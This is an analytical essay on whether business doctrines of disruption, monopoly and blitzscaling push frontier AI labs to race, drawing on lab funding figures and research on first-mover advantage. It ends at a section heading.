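# Business doctrines of disruption and the race to build advanced AI

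## What AI racing is and what a business doctrine could add to it

AI racing occurs when frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, develop or release AI faster than they would choose to if their rivals had to keep to the same pace. Critics worry that racing leaves a lab too little time to find out whether a new model is safe. The usual explanation is simply that the labs compete for the same customers and none wants to be late.

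Another explanation is what founders and investors have learned about business. A business doctrine is a general rule of strategy that managers learn and apply, whether or not evidence supports it in the case at hand. Many readers of Clayton Christensen's theory of disruption, Peter Thiel's case for monopoly and Reid Hoffman's "blitzscaling" have concluded that large rewards go to the company that moves early and keeps rivals out. Lab leaders who absorbed that lesson may hurry more than their market warrants. This is a hypothesis, and simpler ones could also explain the racing.

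### The labs and who pays for them

Five American companies stood at or near the frontier in late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors and customers for funding. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March. It reportedly raised another $11 billion in November, when its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Anthropic became the first major AI lab to list on a stock exchange, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in all (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). Its third-quarter revenue was roughly $17 billion, according to CNBC (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Anthropic S-1*). The two labs' revenues are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts the whole of a sale made through a cloud partner such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its own share (吕,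 2026, *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶*, Yicai). Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams get their funding from their parent companies, whose capital spending in the third quarter was $51.4 billion and $34.9 billion respectively (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Google spent so much that its free cash flow for the quarter was negative. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, had $19.6 billion in capital spending across all its businesses that quarter, and it also leases computing to Anthropic and Google (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). In China, Alibaba and ByteDance are also increasing their capital spending.

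### What counts as a race

Racing is the extra speed that comes from having rivals. A lab that works fast only because customers are waiting, or because its staff expect the technology to cure diseases, would work just as fast without rivals. A release calendar can't show how much of a lab's speed is racing, because that depends on what the lab would do if everyone slowed down together.

Anthropic has come fairly close to answering in public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the document the company had to file before selling shares. He concluded that Anthropic will accept evaluators embedded in the lab unilaterally, but will take further steps to pace frontier development only if the whole industry does. If Anthropic means this, the gap between its present pace and its preferred one is racing by definition. But a promise to slow down when everyone else does is weak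 evidence of what the company would choose, because it requires nothing of Anthropic until everyone else agrees.

吕 quoted an investment manager, Xie Siyuan, who thinks the leading labs would quickly show profits if model companies everywhere stopped expanding and paying for ever larger scale. On that view, a good part of today's spending buys a position in the next generation of models. This is one investor's opinion, but it raises the question of how much a lab would spend if nobody could overtake it.

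People also use "race" for different contests. GZERO Media's *What is the “AI race” anyway?* (2026) connects it with tension between the United States and China. Among companies, the word can mean three things.

In a race to release a product, companies compete to launch first, and the winner gets customers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's business slowed in the first half of 2026, and Deutscher dates the recovery from the June launch of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. This is evidence that releasing a good model helps a lab's business, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI gained anything by releasing the model before a competitor did.

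A race to hold the most capable model has no fixed end. A lab leads only while its model tops the rankings, which may not be long. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave OpenAI and Anthropic the same model score, 174, in a scoreboard from late November. Falling behind can slow a lab's growth. Mowshowitz connects Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter with a period when its models compared poorly with rivals' in practical use. Even the slower growth was about 45% in three months, which would be fast for most companies.

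The third contest is a race to a threshold past which the leader's position changes in kind. The usual candidate is AI that automates AI research, because a lab that had it could build each new model faster. Mowshowitz reads this as Anthropic's core business plan, under the name "closing the loop", and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it does not reach that threshold.

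The three kinds of race put pressure on safety at different stages. A hurried launch leaves less time for testing just before release. A contest to build the best model also leaves less time for training and the research that accompanies it. A lab racing to a threshold might release nothing and use its strongest models for its own research, so anyone who judged its pace by its launches would miss the race. The business doctrines grew out of ordinary product markets, so applying them to a threshold relies on an analogy that needs its own defence.

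### The vocabulary of being first

In business strategy, the first mover, or pioneer, is the first company to sell a product in a new market. De Havilland was the first mover in jet airliners when its Comet entered service in 1952. A fast follower enters soon afterwards and learns from the pioneer, as Boeing did with its 707 after metal fatigue had brought down Comets. First-mover advantage is the extra profit, market share or chance of survival that a company gets from when it enters the market rather than from being a better company. A petrol station that takes the only plot beside a motorway exit has this advantage, because it keeps the passing trade even if a later rival down the road is better run.

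Timing does little by itself to keep a pioneer ahead. It also needs a moat, which is anything that keeps rivals from taking a company's customers or profits. For much of the twentieth century, De Beers's moat was its control over the supply of rough diamonds. Arguments about technology usually focus on two kinds of moat, switching costs and network effects. Switching costs are the time, money and risk to a customer of changing suppliers. For example, a hospital that changes its records software has to transfer every patient's file and retrain every nurse. Network effects make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. A telephone, for instance, was worth very little to its owner if nobody else in town had one.

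Where the moats are deep enough, one company ends up with most of the profit in what is called a winner-take-most market. Microsoft won such a market in the 1990s with its personal-computer operating systems.

The first company to enter a winner-take-most market does not necessarily win it. Google came to dominate web search although several search engines came before it. So a lab leader who believes that AI will have one big winner has a reason to hurry only if they also believe that the winner will be whoever arrives first. People often go from the first belief to the second without noticing.

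### From a doctrine to less safety work

If business doctrines contribute to AI racing, they do so in steps. Founders and funders who have learned them expect a larger prize, meaning the extra gain a lab believes it would get from building advanced AI before its rivals rather than at the same time. They therefore spend more and release sooner. Rivals notice and speed up too, which leaves everyone less time for safety work. Any one of these steps might not happen even if the others do.

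The claim that business doctrine shaped lab leaders' beliefs about the size of the prize would be stronger if former startup founders and venture investors put the prize higher than leaders who came from university research, even though both groups look at the same market. Internal memos that cite a doctrine before a decision would also help. The claim fails if leaders formed their view of the prize from the technology itself, for example because they expected AI to improve itself soon, and picked up the business vocabulary later to explain the plan to investors. Quotations alone cannot settle this, because people like to cite books that agree with them.

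If beliefs then drive spending and release dates, budgets and launches should change when leaders' estimates of the prize change, even if their cash and chips do not. Public statements are a poor test of this. Fitzgerald quotes an Amazon executive who told analysts that AI was "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and that the company could not spread its investment over 25 years, even if that would be convenient. Amazon, which supplies computing to Anthropic, planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026. The remark fits a belief that time is short, but executives also say such things to defend budgets they have already set. In the same round of results, Microsoft cut its expected spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. Beliefs explain little if most changes in spending come from the timing of deliveries. Companies' conduct may be better evidence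 than their statements. SpaceX leases computing to Anthropic and Google, which is hard to reconcile with a conviction that whoever comes first will take everything, though the rent may simply help to pay for Grok.

Launches that fall close together are weak evidence that labs are responding to each other, because labs buy the same generations of chips and may finish training at about the same time. A change of plan is better evidence, such as when a lab brings forward a planned launch date after a rival's announcement or drops a test to keep up. If labs keep to their schedules whatever their rivals do, a lab that hurries endangers people through its own model but does not speed up anyone else's.

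*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes how the responses could build on each other. A company that reduces safety testing to release sooner improves its expected position in the market and worsens its competitors', so they reduce their own testing to match. They all end up investing less in safety than they would have liked, and their relative positions are about the same as before. The argument is based on incentives, as in formal race models, and not on measurements.

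That leaves the loss of safety work itself. Shorter test periods, fewer hours of evaluation per model, or safeguards added after launch would all confirm it, provided they appear only when a rival is close. A shorter schedule alone would not, because a lab can hire more testers or automate some of their work. However, some safety work can't be sped up this way, such as watching how a model behaves over months of use.

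Outside rules can also break this last step, and Grey and Segerie give the best-known example. Drug companies compete fiercely and gain a great deal from reaching the market early, yet rarely race to the bottom on safety. Regulators will not approve an untested drug, courts can make its maker pay for the harm it does, and doctors prefer medicines with a track record. Grey and Segerie judged in 2025 that AI developers faced few such restraints. If they are right about drugs, belief in a large prize makes an industry careless only when the penalties for carelessness are small.

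A lab loses little by being careless when the harm falls on others. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic told prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders, as shareholders, can lose no more than their stake, and most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people who never owned a share. The hazard externality is the part of the danger created by one lab's speed that falls on others and that the lab therefore does not count.

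### Doctrine or incentive

A company may hurry because being first is profitable, or because its leaders have learned to believe that it is. Outsiders can have trouble telling these reasons apart. Meta has told investors that Muse, its AI agent, needs a great deal of computing to run, that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and that profit will follow once revenue reaches scale. Hoffman advises companies to put growth before efficiency, but a company that had never heard of him would do the same if it had worked out that costs would fall quickly and that the users it won now would stay.

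The incentive and doctrine explanations predict different behavior where being first brings no financial advantage. If labs keep racing into a line of AI business after the figures show that followers do as well as pioneers, doctrine may well be the reason. If they slow down wherever early entry earns nothing extra, incentives are enough to explain their behavior. Doctrine can have the most influence where no figures exist. Nobody can look up what the first lab to automate AI research will earn, so a leader who has to estimate it will borrow a rule from somewhere.

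Grey and Segerie describe something like a rule that people still follow after the conditions that suited it have changed. They say that AI development often follows the motto "move fast and break things", a habit from consumer software, where a failure is an inconvenience. Aviation and nuclear engineers test at length because failures in their fields are severe and irreversible. If labs have carried the habit into work where mistakes do far more harm, it affects their behavior in a way that incentives alone would not. But Grey and Segerie assert that the motto influences labs without tracing that influence through any lab's decisions, and a lab that faces little liability might behave the same way without the motto.

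A doctrine can also become an incentive. If investors believe that the first lab will win, they will fund the lab that seems to be ahead, so even a chief executive who thinks they are wrong has a reason to hurry. Past spending commitments also create pressure to hurry. Parekh puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion and Anthropic's at $895 billion. A company with bills that large needs revenue soon, whether or not its leaders still hold the belief about being first that may have led them to sign.

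How far leaders can act on their own beliefs depends on who can overrule them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust elects a majority of the board. The law also requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to balance shareholders' profit against a stated public purpose. Outside shareholders therefore cannot force the company to move faster by voting, and the convictions of a few people can affect its decisions more than usual.

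The distinction affects which remedies could work. If leaders overrate the prize, better evidence about first movers might persuade them to slow down, and their companies would lose little by doing so. If they have the prize about right, a lab that slows down alone gives up real money, so it would need a rule or agreement that also slows its rivals.

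## What the doctrines of disruption, monopoly and fast growth say

A leader who has to guess how much arriving first is worth may borrow a rule from a business book. The books give more guarded advice than "be first or lose". Christensen wrote about why established companies fail, and W. Chan Kim and Renée Mauborgne wrote about markets with no competitors yet. Thiel wrote about how to build a lasting monopoly, and Hoffman and his co-author Chris Yeh explained how to outgrow rivals. These writers attached conditions to their advice that readers often forget, and they disagree about whether a company should try to be first at all.

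### Why good companies ignore small markets

Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, began by asking why the makers of minicomputers, the cabinet-sized machines that many companies used before desktop computers, collapsed at about the same time. In Harvard Magazine's *Clayton Christensen on disruptive innovation*, he said that the "stupid manager" hypothesis made no sense, because Data General, Prime, Wang and Honeywell collapsed along with Digital Equipment. Bad management was a popular explanation because Ken Olsen, who ran Digital, had dismissed desktop computers as toys.

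Christensen looked for a better explanation in disk drives, where companies came and went so quickly that he could compare several generations of them. According to *The Innovator's Dilemma*, the 1997 book that made him famous, IBM built the first drive in the 1950s; it was the size of a large refrigerator and stored 5 megabytes. Christensen, Suarez and Utterback (1996), in *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries*, counted 17 makers of hard disks in 1976. By 1990 all 17 had failed or sold out to another company, and so had most of the 124 firms that had entered since.

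When a new component let a disk drive store more data, which is what their customers wanted, the established firms usually led the way and kept their position. They struggled with smaller drives, which were worse at what those customers cared about. In 1981 a typical 8-inch drive for minicomputers held 60 megabytes and cost about $50 per megabyte. The new 5.25-inch drives held 10 megabytes and cost about $200 per megabyte, so a minicomputer maker had no reason to buy one. But the smaller drives weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and cost less each, which suited the makers of the first desktop computers. Start-ups sold to those makers and kept improving the drives, which within a few years were good enough for minicomputers too.

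Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) describe the general process of disruption in *Disruptive Innovation*. It begins when products improve faster than customers' needs grow. The established company, or incumbent, then sells more performance than many buyers can use, which leaves room for a simpler product. A newcomer introduces a disruptive innovation, a product that is worse by the usual measures but smaller, cheaper or more convenient. Most innovations are what Christensen calls sustaining, meaning that they improve a product in ways mainstream customers already value.

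The incumbent's managers have sound reasons to leave the newcomer alone. Its market is small, its margins are low, and the incumbent's best customers don't want what it sells. Inside the company, proposals aimed at large markets with known buyers get funded first, even when senior executives want to pursue the new market. Meanwhile the newcomer improves its product and moves into more profitable parts of the market. The incumbent, also seeking higher profits, gives up its least profitable customers with little resistance and concentrates on better ones, until there is no more profitable part of the market left to move into.

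The theory applies only to newcomers that start in one of two places. A low-end foothold is a group of customers who will accept a worse product for less money. Small steel mills and discount stores began with one. A new-market foothold is a group of people who would otherwise buy nothing. In the 1950s RCA aimed transistors at the markets it already served with vacuum tubes. Sony used transistors in portable radios for teenagers, who didn't mind the poor sound because they had no other radio. Sony later used better transistors in televisions and took customers from RCA.

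Both companies had the same transistor, and Christensen and his co-authors conclude that no innovation is inherently disruptive. Whether it disrupts depends on how a company uses it and against whom. The internet helped catalogue retailers do what they already did, but it threatened shops that could not use it to cut costs. Incumbents can also survive disruption. The management scholar Clark Gilbert studied how newspapers responded to the internet and found one that kept its lead in the move from print. Unlike its competitors, it had set up its online business as a separate venture from the outset.

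Christensen argued in his 1997 book that companies gain by entering a new market early but gain little by being first to improve an established product. In disk drives, he put the success rate at 65% for firms that entered new markets with proven technology and 11% for firms that entered established markets with any technology. He and his co-authors wrote in 1996 that the best time to enter the disk drive industry as a whole was a "window of opportunity" just before drives settled into a standard design. Firms that arrived many years earlier were more likely to fail.

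### What does not count as disruption

By 2015 people were using "disruption" for almost anything that hurt a large company. That December, Christensen, Michael Raynor and Rory McDonald restated the theory in the *Harvard Business Review* and complained that the term was "widely misunderstood" (World Economic Forum, *What is disruptive innovation?*, 2016). Their chief example was Uber. Under their test, a disruptive company must either start with low-end customers whom incumbents have neglected or turn people who were not customers into customers (Fortune, 2015). Uber did neither. It started in San Francisco, where plenty of people already took taxis, and offered them a more convenient ride. Wladawsky-Berger (2015), a former IBM executive, also thought Uber was more of a sustaining innovation than a disruptive one.

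The definition of disruption changes the forecast. On Christensen's theory, a newcomer with a better version of an existing product is unlikely to succeed, because incumbents usually fight for their good customers and win. Another article in Fortune (2015) listed a new business model among the necessary conditions for disruption, because a newcomer that makes money in the ordinary way is easy to copy. The restatement also warned against the mantra "disrupt or be disrupted". According to a summary of the advice in Future Screening (2016), an incumbent should keep a business that still makes money and build a new division to pursue the growth that the newcomer has found.

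Little of Christensen's theory of disruption survived in ordinary use. Christensen and colleagues searched publications from 1993 to 2016 and found the theory's vocabulary in 66,773 general-interest articles, against 133 academic articles on management. In the popular version, every ambitious start-up is disruptive and every struggling incumbent is a victim of disruption. This version omits the customers whom incumbents neglect and the idea that the newcomer's product is worse at first, leaving only a warning to hurry.

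### The case against the theory

Some critics object to the theory itself as well as to the loose version. The historian Jill Lepore, also at Harvard, attacked it in the *New Yorker* in June 2014. She argued that Christensen had picked cases that suited him and ended his accounts of them at convenient points. For instance, he described Seagate as a company that struggled with the shift to smaller drives, yet decades later it was still one of the world's largest drive makers. Lepore also doubted that the theory could predict anything. She noted that a fund Christensen started in 2000 to invest according to the theory lost 64% of its value in less than a year, while the Nasdaq index lost 50%.

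Christensen answered Lepore in an interview with *Bloomberg Businessweek*. He agreed that people used the word to justify whatever they wanted to do, but he accused her of treating his first book as if he had written nothing since. Raynor also defended the theory in *Of waves and ripples*. The Seagate example weakens the lesson readers took from Christensen's explanation more than it weakens the explanation itself. A company can ignore a small market for the reasons he gave, lose the early sales there, and still recover. If missing a disruption is not fatal, companies have much less reason to hurry.

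Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They took 77 examples from Christensen's first two books on the subject and asked experts on each industry whether four elements of the theory held. These were that the incumbents had been improving their products along the usual lines, that those products had overshot what customers needed, that the incumbents could have responded but failed to, and that the newcomer's success ruined them. All four elements were present in only 7 of the 77 cases, or 9%.

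That is a poor result for examples that Christensen had chosen himself. Each element could still be present in most cases, because the test requires all four at once. If each held in 60% of cases, independently of the others, only 13% of cases would have all four. Christensen could also object to the fourth element, since the 2015 restatement allowed that some disruptive innovations fail. But if a disruptive newcomer may win or lose, and an incumbent may collapse or recover, few outcomes could count against the theory.

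Its defenders therefore need successful predictions, and they have a few. In 2004 Christensen and two co-authors forecast how new technologies would fare in six industries, and their forecasts proved correct for four. Raynor tested the theory on 48 ventures that Intel had started internally. Researchers who did not know how the ventures had turned out read the business plans and predicted success if the innovation was sustaining and Intel already led the market, or if it was disruptive and Intel had given it an independent unit. The theory improved their predictions by a statistically significant amount.

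In a second test, graduate students at three universities each judged six of the same plans, with the names disguised. At first their picks did no better than the ventures' actual survival rate of about 10%. After a basic lesson in the theory, they did significantly better on six more plans. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that survival is a crude measure for a theory about who comes to lead a market. The tests also came from one of the theory's co-authors. They provide some evidence that the theory helps people sort ventures, which is more than Lepore allowed, but far too little to establish it as a law of business.

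When Apple entered the phone market in 2007, it started at the expensive end, yet the iPhone ruined established makers such as Nokia. Stratechery's *Beyond Disruption* observes that the iPhone confounded Christensen's theory, even though Apple, as the theory predicts, never took it down-market. Evidently a newcomer can sometimes win with a better product at a higher price, so a challenger that fails Christensen's test can still be a threat.

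### ChatGPT against Google Search

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people said it would disrupt Google. In Christensen's sense, that claim must be about a particular business, such as Google Search, which is free to use and earns its money from advertisements.

ChatGPT did not have a low-end foothold. Its first version was free, but so was Google, and nobody switched to save money. The case for a new-market foothold is better. Anthony (2025), in *I left consulting to begin teaching at Dartmouth*, attributes part of ChatGPT's rapid growth to countries that lack strong health and education systems. Anthony argues that people there compare it with having no teacher or doctor, not with a skilled one. These are the people Christensen meant, who would otherwise go without. But this makes ChatGPT a new-market entrant in tutoring or medical advice, not in search, where people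 could already use Google.

ChatGPT most clearly meets the criterion that a disruptive product is worse at first by the usual measures. It was certainly worse as a search engine, because it invented facts, could not look anything up on the web and gave no links to check. But it could hold a conversation and write the essay or the email itself.

Like Christensen's incumbents, Google also had some reason to hold back, because a written answer cost more to compute than a page of links and left less room for advertisements. But those incumbents give up the customers in question because those customers are worth little to them, whereas Google depends on people who search. It announced its own chatbot within three months. It later put AI answers above its ordinary search results, much as RCA had used transistors in its existing markets. Christensen and colleagues call this "cramming" and say that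 it can turn a disruptive innovation into a sustaining one.

ChatGPT fits the disruption pattern least well in its business model. Anthony considers the business models of OpenAI and Anthropic neither new nor hard for Google, Microsoft or Amazon to copy, and expects the labs to have "finite lives as standalone providers" unless they find a distinctive way to make money. In the last stage of disruption, the newcomer moves upmarket and the incumbent retreats. ChatGPT has improved enormously and can now search the web, but Google's search revenue was still growing in late 2025, three years after ChatGPT's launch. This doesn't rule out disruption, which can take much longer than three years.

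Anthony gives no verdict on this contest. The criteria suggest that ChatGPT is not a disruption of Google Search in Christensen's sense, though it may be one for tutoring companies. ChatGPT was a worse product with new attractions, but it went after customers Google wanted to keep, with a business Google could copy.

The race to build the most capable model fits the theory of disruption even less well. Labs are improving what their paying customers already value, which Christensen called sustaining innovation. He thought that newcomers usually lose such contests and that being first in them earns little. An executive who cites disruption as a reason to rush out a slightly better model has the theory backwards. Someone who took it seriously would look at small, cheap models for people who can't pay for the best ones.

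### Blue Ocean Strategy

Kim and Mauborgne, who teach at the business school INSEAD, are more interested in escaping rivals than in toppling them. In *Blue Ocean Strategy*, Kim and Mauborgne (2005) write that fifteen years of research suggests competition should not be at the core of strategy. They call existing markets red oceans, because companies bloody one another there over limited demand, and uncontested markets blue oceans. In *Value innovation* (Kim and Mauborgne, 2005), they think that beating rivals is no longer enough to prosper because supply exceeds demand in more and more industries.

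In Kim and Mauborgne's method, managers list everything an industry's companies compete on, then decide which of these to drop, reduce or improve, and what to add that the industry has never offered. The standard example is Cirque du Soleil, the Canadian circus company. It dropped animals and star performers, which cost circuses a great deal, and added a storyline and original music. Adults who would never have gone to a circus paid theatre prices to see it. The savings paid for the additions, so the company offered customers more while spending less. Kim and Mauborgne call this value innovation.

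*Blue Ocean Strategy* sets four conditions in a fixed order. First, the product must be unusually useful to buyers. A new technology that doesn't meet this condition is not a blue ocean, however impressive it is. Second, most of the intended buyers must be able to pay the price. Third, the company must get its costs low enough to make a profit at that price. Fourth, it must deal with whatever would stop people adopting the product.

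*Blue Ocean Strategy* supports its advice with a study of new business launches at 108 companies. Launches that only extended existing lines made up 86% of the total and brought in 39% of the profits, while the 14% that aimed to create new markets, or "blue oceans", brought in 61%. Those figures are less persuasive than they look, because a blue ocean is easier to recognize once it has made money, and a failed attempt to create a market tends to look afterwards like an ordinary bad product.

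*Blue Ocean Strategy* treats being early as a by-product, though its doctrine might seem closest to the slogan because a company that creates a market is by definition the first in it. An online summary of the book lists "Pushing First-Mover Advantage" among ten common traps, on the ground that tying an innovation to value matters more than speed. Kim and Mauborgne think that a good blue ocean often goes ten to fifteen years without a serious challenge, but that imitators eventually arrive. They advise a company to look for a new blue ocean once rivals' offerings start to look like its own.

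Popular accounts of blue ocean strategy keep the image of the empty sea but tend to leave out the warning about watching rivals. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Strategy, Value Innovation, and the Knowledge Economy*, Kim and Mauborgne describe how IBM and Compaq, competing over personal computers in the 1980s, both made over-designed, overpriced machines and missed the growing demand for cheap ones. They argue that strategy driven by competition leads companies to imitate one another and use their talent to react to rivals' daily moves. By their reasoning, an AI lab that brings forward a launch because a rival has announced one is making the same mistake as IBM.

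### Thiel's last mover

Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook, wants a company to escape competition permanently. His argument in *Zero to One* (2014), written with Blake Masters, starts from ordinary economics. Companies that sell the same thing undercut one another until none makes much profit, while a company that offers something nobody else can supply sets its own price. *Zero to One by Peter Thiel*, a set of reader's notes, gives his conclusion that failed companies are all alike in that they "failed to escape competition".

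Monopolies usually have a bad name, so Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) asks whether the advice to build one is a plot against the public. Thiel's defence is that a restaurant with dozens of near-identical neighbors has to think about survival all the time, whereas a company with Google's profits can care about its workers and the wider world. This defence works best for monopolists who have invented something. Monopoly gives them the means to be careful, but also less need to be, because they have no rivals.

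Thiel's view of timing comes from how investors value companies. A business is worth all the money it will make in the future, with later money discounted because people prefer to have it sooner. Suppose a pioneer earns $10 million a year for three years, until a better competitor takes its customers. At a discount rate of 10% a year, those profits are worth about $25 million at the start. A second company earns nothing for four years and then $10 million a year for twenty. It is worth about $58 million, more than twice as much, even though its profits start later.

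Thiel therefore prefers the last mover, the company that makes "the last great development in a specific market" (quoted in *Book Summary Of Zero To One By Peter Thiel*) and then enjoys years or decades of monopoly profits. His example is search, where Google arrived after Yahoo and lasted. In *Last-Mover Advantage*, McLellan (2021) recalls Thiel's lecture on the same theme to Sam Altman's start-up class at Stanford. Thiel said that White moves first in chess but the last mover wins, though he admitted that the comparison was a bit too cute.

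*Last Mover Advantage*, another reader's notes, says that a company becomes the last mover by starting very small, dominating a niche and then expanding into neighboring markets. Amazon began with books, Facebook with Harvard students and PayPal with people who sold a lot on eBay. A general-purpose assistant that anyone in the world can use from its first day is close to the opposite of what Thiel tells a start-up to launch. He also advises founders not to talk of disrupting anyone, because it makes enemies who will try to stop them. He expects a lasting monopoly to rest on some combination of technology far better than the alternatives, network effects, economies of scale and a strong brand.

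Readers who remember only the monopoly miss Thiel's advice to start small and be patient. A weakness of his advice is that nobody can tell who the last mover is until years have passed without a successor. Yahoo's managers could have believed that they were making the last great development in search. A founder can, however, check for network effects or better technology, and Thiel's argument depends mostly on those.

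His preference for being last would become a reason to hurry if some breakthrough stopped everyone else from ever catching up, because the first company to reach it would also be the last mover.

### Blitzscaling

Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, comes nearest to telling companies to race. In *Blitzscaling From Startup to Scaleup*, from Greylock, the venture capital firm where he is a partner, he defines blitzscaling as putting speed before efficiency amid uncertainty. A company doing this knowingly wastes money, hires with less discipline than it should, and spends on growth before it knows what each new customer costs. But Hoffman immediately adds that the goal is "Not first mover, but first to scale." The Computer History Museum's *Blitzscaling* reports that he made the same point in a 2018 talk, saying that growing fast is more important than being first.

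The mechanism depends on size bringing advantages that a smaller rival can't buy. One is network effects. Another is that investors and talented employees are drawn to the leading company, which puts it further ahead. Hoffman calls this first-scaler advantage. If it is strong enough, the first company to grow large can fix its inefficiencies later, and an efficient competitor that arrives second can't catch up.

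The book opens with Airbnb in 2011, when it had about 40 employees. A German copy called Wimdu had raised $90 million and was hiring hundreds of people to take over the European market. Airbnb's founders refused to buy it out. They raised money, opened offices across Europe and outgrew Wimdu. Airbnb was not the first company to let people rent out their homes online, and it could have lost Europe to a company that started even later.

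Hoffman and Yeh don't recommend blitzscaling to everyone. In *The Blitzscaling Basics*, Hoffman and Yeh (2019) write that the opportunity comes when a start-up already has an excellent product, a large and clear market, and a reliable way of reaching customers. Shortform, which publishes book summaries, says a company should hold off when customers don't yet want the product, the business model doesn't work, or market conditions are wrong. If speed would bring no lasting advantage, the company should follow the traditional rules. In the book's part on responsible blitzscaling, Hoffman and Yeh also want companies to take risks to a whole system more seriously than risks that stay contained. People tend to leave out these limits when they shorten the idea to "grow at all costs".

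In a passage Quotewise attributes to him, Hoffman calls the threat of competition the most common driver of blitzscaling. Without competitors, he says, a company would still want to grow quickly, but it might prefer "the less risky fastscaling approach". Fastscaling is his term for spending heavily on growth once most of the uncertainty is gone, so the company knows roughly what its money will buy. Choosing blitzscaling over fastscaling because of competitors means accepting more risk, which is very nearly what racing would mean for an AI lab.

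The conditions are hard to apply. A company should know that its business model works, yet the doctrine is meant for times when it lacks basic facts such as the cost of winning a customer. Founders who are already inclined to hurry can easily decide that they qualify. If two rivals both read the book and conclude that they should blitzscale, at most one can be first to scale, and the other will have operated very inefficiently without gaining that advantage.

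### Four answers about being first

The four doctrines give different advice to a company that is thinking about timing.

| Doctrine | Should a company try to be first? | What matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Early in a neglected market, yes; with improvements to an existing product, it gains little | Starting with customers whom incumbents don't want |
| Blue Ocean Strategy | Only as a result of creating a market | Offering buyers more value at a lower cost |
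| *Zero to One* | No, it is better to be last | Keeping the profits for decades |
| Blitzscaling | First to reach a large size, not first to enter | A market in which size brings a lasting advantage |

Suppose a rival releases a model slightly better than the one a lab plans to launch in three months. Kim and Mauborgne would tell the lab to stop watching the rival and ask what buyers lack. Christensen would say that a slightly better model is a sustaining innovation and that the order of release matters little. Thiel would ask whether either model will still be earning money in ten years. Only Hoffman might tell the lab to speed up, and only if the users the rival wins in those three months are likely to stay and bring others.

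People can assemble "be first or lose" from parts of these doctrines, though it matches none of them. Thiel describes a prize that lasts for decades, Hoffman adds the idea that whoever grows fastest will take it, and disruption theory adds the fear that a comfortable company is about to fail. The combination is far more urgent than any of the books because it leaves out the restrictions that came with each idea, such as Thiel's advice to start in a small niche or Hoffman's requirement of a working business model.

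## How first movers have fared in other industries

"Be first or lose" rests on the claim that early companies end up better off than later ones. Researchers have been testing that claim since the 1970s, and at first the evidence seemed to support it. Business schools were teaching managers to be first, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail?* reports that in PIMS, a large database of business results, pioneers had an average market share of about 30%, compared with 19% for early followers and 13% for late entrants. *Advertising Age* also checked on 25 brands that had led their markets in 1923 and found that 19 still led sixty years later.

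Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery reviewed the research in a 1988 article, *First-Mover Advantages*. It popularized the term, although Lieberman and Montgomery were asking for proof that such advantages existed. Blank (2010), in *Why Pioneers Have Arrows In Their Backs*, recalls venture capitalists using the phrase during the dot-com boom to justify reckless "get big fast" strategies. He thinks the more cautious retrospective that Lieberman and Montgomery published in 1998 came too late to stop them.

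### Four sources of advantage and what works against them

In *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a 2012 handbook chapter, Lieberman and Montgomery recognize four mechanisms that could produce a first-mover advantage. They advise readers to be suspicious when someone claims such an advantage without naming a mechanism.

A pioneer may be able to keep its technology to itself through patents or secrecy, or gain experience that lowers its costs before rivals can lower theirs. These protections are often weak. The economist Edwin Mansfield found that imitators could copy patented innovations for about 65% of what the pioneer had spent, and had copied 60% of them within four years.

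The pioneer can also be first to take scarce assets such as a raw material, a good site or a place in customers' minds. Denstadli and colleagues studied discount grocery chains in Trondheim, Norway, and found that the pioneer kept its advantage even though the chains' shops were much the same.

Switching costs favor the company that signs up customers first, because later entrants have to spend more to win them away. Some of these costs build up as customers train their staff or buy accessories. Sellers create others on purpose, as airlines do with frequent-flyer programs.

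Network effects give the pioneer the first chance to build the largest group of users, but customers want the largest network, and a later company may build it. CBS, for example, launched a color television system whose broadcasts existing black-and-white sets could not receive. The system failed, and color television became popular only after RCA introduced a compatible one. In a study of 45 office products and consumer durables, Srinivasan and colleagues found that strong network effects on average shortened the time pioneers survived, though they could lengthen it when the product was radical or technologically intense.

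Going first also has disadvantages. The pioneer pays to teach buyers what the product is for and to build the infrastructure it needs, and followers benefit from both without paying. Followers can also wait while the pioneer finds out which designs customers dislike. Christensen and his co-authors found that this kind of waiting helped companies in the disk drive industry.

A first mover may also lose its lead when the technology changes. Transitron, an early semiconductor company, made its products from germanium and paid too little attention to silicon, which replaced it. Docutel sold the original automatic teller machines but lost out once banks needed machines that could transfer funds electronically. A pioneer often sees such a change coming but responds slowly because it has factories to pay for and a better product would take sales from its existing one. Lieberman and Montgomery call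 this incumbent inertia. It resembles Christensen's account of why good companies fail, except that here the struggling company created the market.

Lieberman and Montgomery think the benefits of following are often stronger than those of leading. Pioneers also face competition sooner than they used to. Agarwal and Gort examined 46 major product innovations and found that the average time before a pioneer's first competitor entered the market fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations from 1967 to 1986.

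### Counting the pioneers that failed

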